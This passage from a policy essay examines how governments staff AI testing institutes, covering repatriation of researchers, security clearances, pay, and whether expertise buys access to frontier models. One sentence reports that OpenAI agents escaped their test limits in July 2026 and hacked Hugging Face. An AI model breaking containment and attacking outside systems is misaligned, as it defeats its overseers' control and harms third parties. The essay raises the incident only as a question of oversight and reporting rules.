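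People also leave testing bodies for AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A government can forbid such moves, but strict rules would put off some of the people it wants to hire.

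Security vetting is a particular problem for returnees. Not every job at AISI requires it, but British checks usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. Someone who has spent eight years learning how frontier models work in Californian laboratories will therefore fail the residence test. A returning citizen may wait longer for access to secret intelligence than a less experienced colleague who never left.

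The United States hires from a narrower pool. Federal agencies normally give permanent jobs only to American citizens, and security clearances generally require citizenship. Nearly two thirds of NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree abroad. Many have since become citizens, and an agency can sometimes use contractors or make exceptions, but the citizenship rule must still exclude a large part of the country's AI talent, including many of the recent graduates whom a testing center could most easily afford.

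Chinese-born researchers who become American citizens still face difficulty getting a clearance, because investigators consider their foreign relatives, contacts and interests. This caution has a historical basis. Strider (2022) counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. At least 59 of them won places in Thousand Talents or its youth branch. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one of those held a clearance for top secret nuclear information.

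That is fewer than five returnees a year, though, and Strider did not accuse all of them of taking secrets. In 2026 the House committee on China opened a channel on its website for reporting scientific collaborations with organisations linked to China's defence industry, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the idea. A Chinese-born evaluator who still publishes with a former classmate in Beijing might reasonably decide that a company job is safer than a government one.

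No one knows how many good evaluators the American testing center has lost in this way. The survey evidence on fear among scientists of Chinese descent concerns federal grants, so we can only infer that they would avoid federal jobs for the same reasons. Salary alone can't explain why Britain has done better, because the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, about the same as AISI's maximum. The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His resignation and the center's small budget probably put off more applicants than the clearance forms did.

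### Does expertise have to come first?

Supporters of building expertise at home argue that no government can regulate what its officials don't understand. A regulator without testers has to accept a company's description of its own model, or, as the former prime minister Rishi Sunak put it, let companies "mark their own homework". Supporters can also argue that expertise helps a government get access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, and it published findings within six days. Anthropic had little reason to share the model with a government body that couldn't give it useful feedback.

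The opposing view is that oversight depends on where developers are based and what the law lets a government demand. AISI's record also supports this view. Five months after the Mythos tests, it lost early access to new models because of a request from the White House, although it had the same testers as before. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Onwurah had to ask the minister whether companies were required to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and more evaluators in London would not have answered either question.

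The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a shortage of skilled staff and the other a lack of access to models. An extra evaluator helps most when a government has access but lacks the staff to use it fully, as is probably true of the EU's AI Office and of most governments testing open models. The benefit is smallest when a company or foreign government can refuse access.

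The argument over Mythos is about whether a government's expertise can get it access that the law does not provide. I think it can, but only for as long as the company allows. Such access is useful but a weak basis for regulation, because the company can withdraw it just when the results become awkward. Still, good inspectors take years to train, so a government that waits for the law before it starts hiring will be late.

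So the benefit of repatriation to oversight depends heavily on the country. China has developers, legal power and plenty of researchers, so it mainly needs the state to decide to test AI for dangerous abilities. One more returnee would hardly affect that decision, unless they were as well placed as Xue. The United States also has developers and researchers, and it seems to lack money, stability and workable hiring rules more than it lacks candidates.

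### What a few dozen evaluators could do for a smaller state

A smaller state is more likely to be short of people, and the cost of hiring them is modest. Thirty evaluators paid at AISI's top rate would cost about $6 million a year, and computing, security and offices could easily double that. Canada's institute receives about C$10 million a year (roughly $7 million), so it could cover those salaries but would have little left for running tests.

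Under South Korea's plan, each of the 20 AI experts the ministry wants to bring home could receive about $1.1 million a year for salary and research, enough to pay five or six evaluators at the British maximum. The ministry's 25 billion won a year for the scheme would pay more than 90. The government may well prefer 20 people who can help its companies train better models. But if it wanted oversight, the same money would buy much more of it at a testing institute.

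Thirty people could not test every new model for every danger, because there would be only six each for hacking, biology and chemistry, loss of human control, attacks on safeguards, and the software that runs the tests. But they could check openly released models within weeks, look for failures in the national language that English-speaking testers would miss, and help hospital and power grid operators prepare for abilities that will soon be widely available. They would also let the country contribute to joint tests instead of only receiving the results.

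Such a team would be fragile. If evaluators stay for two years on average, as a "tour of duty" suggests, a team of 30 must hire 15 people every year. Losing two chemists could halt its chemical weapons evaluations until it found replacements. A repatriation program might help, because people who go home often have family reasons to stay. China's youth awards require three years of full-time work in the country, and a small state could attach a similar condition to a post in its testing institute, perhaps followed by a university position.

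But limiting a program to nationals also shrinks an already tiny pool of candidates. There may be only a handful of Norwegians or Malaysians with experience testing frontier models, and some would have gone home anyway. Britain recruited Americans and New Zealanders because it would take almost anyone with the skills. A smaller state would probably do best to advertise the posts to everyone and expect its citizens abroad to be the most likely to accept.

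Building oversight capacity might not require moving many people. In 2025 Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and in 2026 Australia opened its own AI security center. The visit was surely not the only cause, but a new institute can learn a lot from a few weeks with people who have already built one. It could also send staff to London for a year, if Britain agreed to host them and the American companies did not object.
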